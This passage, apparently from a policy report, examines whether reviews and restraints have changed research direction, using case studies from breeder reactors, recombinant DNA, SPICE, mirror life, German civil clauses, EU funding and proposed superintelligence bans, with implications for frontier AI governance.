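| **Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra** | Release | OpenAI's leaders | Yes | No release |
| **New York's bias audits** | Use of hiring software | The employer | The auditor cannot | 18 of 391 employers had posted audits |
| **Canada's assessments** | Use of a system by a federal department | The department, or ministers at the highest level | Yes | Unknown |
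| **Tests under Executive Order 14409** | Release of a model with advanced hacking abilities | The developer | The government cannot under this order | No public results |
| **US export controls, June 2026** | Access to two Anthropic models | The Commerce Department | Yes | Both offline for nearly three weeks, then back with new safeguards |
| **EU powers over general-purpose models** | Sale in the EU | The European Commission | Only by restricting or withdrawing a model | Too early to tell |

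## Has review ever changed the direction of research?

OpenAI's pause over Astra concerned a single model, and the company went on to build more advanced ones. It is hard to find a review that led anyone to give up a whole line of AI research, so the best evidence comes from nuclear power, genetics, climate engineering and synthetic biology.

The restraints in these cases differ in strength. Somebody can enforce a binding limit, for example by refusing money or permission. In a voluntary pause, researchers stop by choice and can resume when they like. An appeal is a request for a limit or a pause and does not create one.

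### The breeder-reactor ruling

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission was developing a breeder reactor, which turns a common form of uranium into plutonium and so makes more fuel than it uses. President Nixon wanted a successful demonstration by 1980, and the Commission expected to spend more than $2 billion of federal money. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information sued because the Commission had written environmental statements for individual facilities but none for the whole programme.

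The Commission argued that the law covered only particular facilities, and that a statement on the programme would be premature because it would have to look "into the crystal ball". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). The judges reasoned much as Collingridge did in his dilemma seven years later. They said that once a government has paid to make a technology commercially ready, the investment creates pressure to use it, and an assessment at that point comes too late. They also said that choices about "the direction of research and development" would determine which technologies existed 10, 20 or 30 years later. The Commission had admitted that its spending on this reactor was slowing work on alternatives.

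The judges did not expect the Commission to forecast the year 2000 exactly, and they let it give less detail than a highway agency predicting traffic. *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973), a legal commentary from the same year, noted that the ruling extended environmental law to the earliest phases of an agency's planning. But the court could only require a statement, not stop the programme. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that judges may not demand a statement before an agency has made a formal proposal.

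The Commission wrote its statement and continued the programme. Congress ended the main demonstration project, at Clinch River in Tennessee, in 1983. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River*, the project's cost had by then risen far above the original estimate of $400 million, and new finds had doubled US uranium reserves. Many people also feared that trade in plutonium would help more countries build nuclear weapons. The review may have contributed indirectly to the cancellation by giving opponents an official document to argue about. *The Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, attributed delays at Clinch River and shifts in the programme's direction to years of controversy.

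Green's *The slow death of fast reactors* quotes the physicist Thomas Cochran, a critic of the technology, who lists failed programmes in France, Britain, Germany, Japan and Italy as well as the US. The American ruling did not apply in the other five countries, so the economics of breeder reactors probably mattered more than the environmental statement did.

### The recombinant-DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut, and colleagues worried that the bacteria could escape and spread cancer. In April 1974 Berg led a National Academy of Sciences committee of prominent biologists to decide what to do.

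The committee asked scientists to temporarily halt the most dangerous experiments. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international conference. According to *Asilomar Conference*, all three happened. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says the voluntary pause was "universally observed".

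About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded. The guidelines at first prohibited a few kinds of experiment, but the NIH relaxed most of the rules over the following years.

The voluntary pause of about seven months led to binding rules on how to do the research but did not change its direction. Few people involved seem to have expected it to. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and one of the inventors helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. James Watson, who had served on Berg's committee, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations. That seems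 too harsh, because nobody yet knew how dangerous the experiments were and a delay of a few months did little harm.

The same people ran the experiments, called the pause and wrote the advice on ending it. This helps explain why everyone complied, but it also makes their decision to resume the experiments unsurprising.

### The SPICE balloon

SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, was a British project on cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Three public research councils funded it in 2010. The team planned to test the equipment by spraying water from a hose held up by a balloon one kilometre above the ground.

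The water was harmless, so a review of the trial's direct effects would have found little wrong. One of the funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), instead used a "stage gate", a point at which a project has to satisfy reviewers before it gets the next part of its money. The panel had an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and an adviser to an environmental group. They applied five criteria drawn from responsible innovation:

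- The trial was safe, and the team had identified and managed the main risks.
- It complied with the relevant regulations.
- The team would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to everyone concerned.
- The team had described future uses and effects, and planned to review them as new information arrived.
- The team had ways to find out what the public and other interested groups thought about those uses.

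In June 2011 the panel accepted the plans on safety and regulation but wanted more work on communication, future uses and public views. The EPSRC postponed the trial that September, while environmental groups campaigned against it. The project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the trial in May 2012. He gave two other reasons: there were no agreed rules for such experiments, and people connected with the project had applied for a patent on similar technology, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The team continued its computer modelling and laboratory work.

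The Research Excellence Framework's *Governing science and technology responsibly* credits the responsible-innovation review with "resulting in the withdrawal of the trial". A university wrote that account for a national exercise that rewards evidence of impact, so it had a reason to claim credit. The review clearly helped get the trial postponed, because the panel's unmet criteria gave the funder grounds to hold it back. Whether the review also helped get the trial cancelled is less certain, since the patent alone might have been enough.

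The review stopped only one outdoor test. In 2025 another British public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments.

### The call not to create mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use only the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might not recognise it, and it could spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

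In December 2024 an international group of scientists published a technical report and an article in *Science* warning against making a mirror organism. Kate Adamala, one of the group, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* says that some scientists think mirror life is more than ten years away, and that others question calling for a moratorium before anyone knows whether mirror life is possible.

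Several bodies have since repeated the warning. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that scientists at a 2025 conference signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. One biosecurity expert was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium at once. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises US policymakers to start on laws and treaties now because these take so long. These calls are not yet binding, though some researchers have voluntarily held back.

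The main dispute is over where research should stop. A complete mirror cell would be easy enough to define, but individual mirror molecules carry little risk and could make good drugs, since they seem to last longer in the body. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a debate in *Nature* over whether to restrict work on these molecules too. Each new part brings a whole cell closer. The UN's scientific advisory board found in March 2026 that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes, according to BBC Science Focus. If funders ban only the finished cell, somebody could do nearly all the work without breaking the ban.

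The mirror-life call is still the best example of scientists questioning a goal before anyone has a product to sell. Its success depends on what researchers do as the goal becomes easier to reach.

### Civil clauses at German universities

A civil clause (*Zivilklausel*) commits a German university to research for peaceful purposes only. The University of Bremen adopted an early one in 1986. The trade union ver.di counts about 70 universities with clauses of varying scope, and the states of Bremen and Thuringia have written them into law. The clauses aren't specific to AI, but a university could use one to turn down a contract for missile guidance software.

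A civil clause works poorly when research has both civilian and military uses. AStA Paderborn's *Civil Clause (Zivilklausel)* (2026), a student union's guide, gives the examples of a navigation system and a robotic arm. A university that rejected everything an army might use would have to give up much of robotics and computer vision. If it rejects only projects with a stated military purpose, researchers can describe the same work in civilian terms.

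Enforcement can depend on people inside the university noticing and complaining. In October 2025, the University of Hamburg student parliament's *Prüfung auf Einhaltung der Zivilklausel!* accused the science faculty of breaking the university's civil clause by working with the arms company Thales. The students also linked offers from such companies to a shortage of basic funding, which leaves gaps in teaching that companies are willing to fill.

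Politicians have put more pressure on the clauses since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada and Scheffran, 2026) describes growing demands for universities to serve military and security aims. The CDU-Fraktion Berlin (2025), the conservative group in Berlin's parliament, called for the clauses to be abolished. Bavaria has gone further and passed a law that prohibits restricting research to civilian uses and lets the German and allied armed forces use the results.

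In March 2026 Bavaria's constitutional court upheld most of that law (Stemmler 2026, *Zum Abschuss freigegeben*). The court reasoned that a ban on civil clauses protects the freedom of individual researchers who might want to do military work. But it struck down a provision that would have forced universities to cooperate with the army when national security required it, because this violated academic freedom and the rule of law. Junge Welt's *Teilerfolg* (2026) calls the result a partial success. Bavarian universities therefore cannot rule out military research for all their staff, though individual professors can still refuse to do it. A month later the German Rectors' Conference insisted in *On security-related research and development at universities* (2026) that universities decide for themselves what they contribute to security.

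Nobody seems to have measured how much military research the clauses prevented. In *Zeitenwende?*, which was published by a foundation close to the CDU, Rieck (2024) argues against the clauses and says that military research in Germany lost much of its relative importance after 1990. If so, many universities with clauses may have given up work that few people were offering to fund. Rieck also complains that the clauses put universities at a disadvantage to non-university research institutes. An institute without a clause can take the contract and write the missile software instead.

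The hypothetical unrest model could probably pass under a civil clause, because an interior ministry and its police are civilian.

### The civilian-only condition in EU funding

The EU has applied a similar limit through its budget. Horizon Europe, its main research programme until the end of 2027, requires nearly all the research it funds to focus exclusively on civil applications, and military research has a separate fund. The European Commission can refuse to fund projects that don't meet this condition, but the condition covers a project's purpose rather than everything others might later do with the results. For example, a method for recognising objects in video could be funded as road-safety research and later used in a military drone.

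EU governments now want to loosen the condition. On 24 June 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) set out their position on the 2028–2034 programme. It makes "dual-use by design" a general principle, so that applicants and officials would consider both civilian and military uses across much of the programme. According to ERA Portal Austria (2026), the position includes limited support for defence applications. The European University Association (EUA) warns that this could weaken the programme's civil character and would prefer clearly identified calls for dual-use work, with strong safeguards. Negotiations are continuing.

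If the change goes through, it will be a fairly clear example of a funder altering the direction of research, though towards military uses. It will also take effect before applicants have designed their projects. A binding condition can therefore last for many years and still be dropped when the politicians who control the funding change their minds.

### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

The most ambitious attempt to limit the direction of AI research was a short public statement released on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)) and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers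 and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and five Nobel laureates among the first to sign. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, organised the statement, which no developer has to follow.

Nearly a year later, politicians in two countries turned the idea into bills. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused to back the bill but was reportedly exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills from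 individual MPs very rarely become law without government support.

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must stay in control of AI (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He listed four principles: control at every level, transparency about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves good ends. He wants to build on them when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies next year. All four allow developers to keep building more capable models, so Burnham responded to the campaigners' worry without accepting their demand.

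In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a stricter bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and require developers to submit plans before starting work. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. President Trump has rejected what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI and says the country that wins superintelligence wins outright, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

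The bill's definitions are also a problem. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which many people would say today's best models already do. It would also ban "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection to the wording is serious, and if the sponsors narrowed the definition to meet it, the bill might miss the system they fear.

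AI companies have also talked about slowing down. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers made in September. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. As of early December 2026, no government appeared to have banned developing superintelligence.

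### Four conditions that seem to help

Restraint was easiest where so few people could do the work that they could agree among themselves, everyone could see when somebody crossed the boundary, the decision came before large investments or many customers, and somebody could withhold money or permission.

| Case | Kind of restraint | Few actors | Visible boundary | Early timing | Who could refuse |
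|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Breeder reactors** | Binding duty to assess, with no duty to stop | Yes | Yes | Partly, after large spending had begun | Congress |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Voluntary pause, then binding rules for grant holders | Yes | Mostly | Yes | The NIH, for its own grants |
| **SPICE** | Binding hold on one trial | Yes | Yes | Yes | The funder |
| **Mirror life** | Appeal, with some voluntary restraint | Yes | For a whole cell | Yes | Funders and governments |
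| **Civil clauses** | Binding limit inside one university | No | No | Sometimes | The university, where the state allows it |
| **EU civilian-only funding** | Binding limit on grants | No | Partly | Yes | The European Commission |
| **Superintelligence** | Appeal | Among leading developers | No | Doubtful | Governments |

These are seven well-known cases, and someone who chose others might find a different pattern. The four conditions also seem to help more with stopping research than with preventing it from resuming. SPICE met all four, but another public body funded outdoor experiments 13 years later.

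Frontier AI, meaning work on the most capable models, meets the condition of few actors fairly well. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, although Chinese developers release strong models that anyone can download. The boundary is much harder to see, because abilities improve gradually and a model can gain several from the same training. Governments could set a threshold for computing power instead, but a capable model can fall below it, as o1-mini probably would have.

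Review is already poorly timed for general-purpose models, which have customers and large investments behind them. It may be better timed for AI that builds its successors without human help. In a letter that Burnham read to the committee, Britain's AI Security Institute said companies were using AI to build their next models, but that it was highly uncertain how far this would go. Grant-makers cannot stop a company that funds its research from its own revenue. Governments could stop one, and the US export controls of June 2026 took two finished models offline, but nobody has used such a power to end a line of research.

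Thousands of university groups work on AI, often with cheap equipment, and a method for tracking wildlife may differ little from one for tracking people. But funders can refuse to pay for a project before it starts. In 2011, IARPA could have declined to commission riot forecasts without defining every kind of dangerous AI, though it could not have stopped a company or another government from commissioning them.

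### Would it have happened anyway?

A sceptic can explain most of these cases without giving review much credit, by arguing that reviewers succeed only when they oppose something that was about to fail. Breeder reactors were too expensive, the geneticists always meant to continue, and nobody could build a mirror cell.

Even if review has some effect, sceptics can be right that most of the reviewed programmes that ended would have ended anyway. Suppose 80% of large reactor programmes would end without a review of their direction and 90% would end with one. If review never keeps a programme going, it accounts for about one in nine of the reviewed programmes that end, since (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.9 is about 0.11. Counting every cancelled programme that had been reviewed as a success for review would exaggerate its effect ninefold.

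To measure these effects, researchers need to estimate what would probably have happened without the warning or the clause. For mirror life, they could count grants and papers aimed at a mirror cell before and after December 2024, and compare the change with work on ordinary synthetic cells, which faces similar technical obstacles. If only the mirror work shrank, the warning probably had an effect. For civil clauses, they could compare universities that lose a clause with similar ones that keep it, and check whether military contracts rise only at the former. They should also count contracts at nearby institutes, in case the work only moved between institutions.

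Dated records can help show whether a review changed a particular project. In the SPICE case, the funder's letters and the panel's minutes could show whether anyone was thinking of cancelling before the patent became a problem. For an AI developer that pauses or drops a line of research, the most useful documents would be the budget and training schedule from before the review. If the company had already planned to move the project's staff and computers elsewhere, the review probably changed very little.
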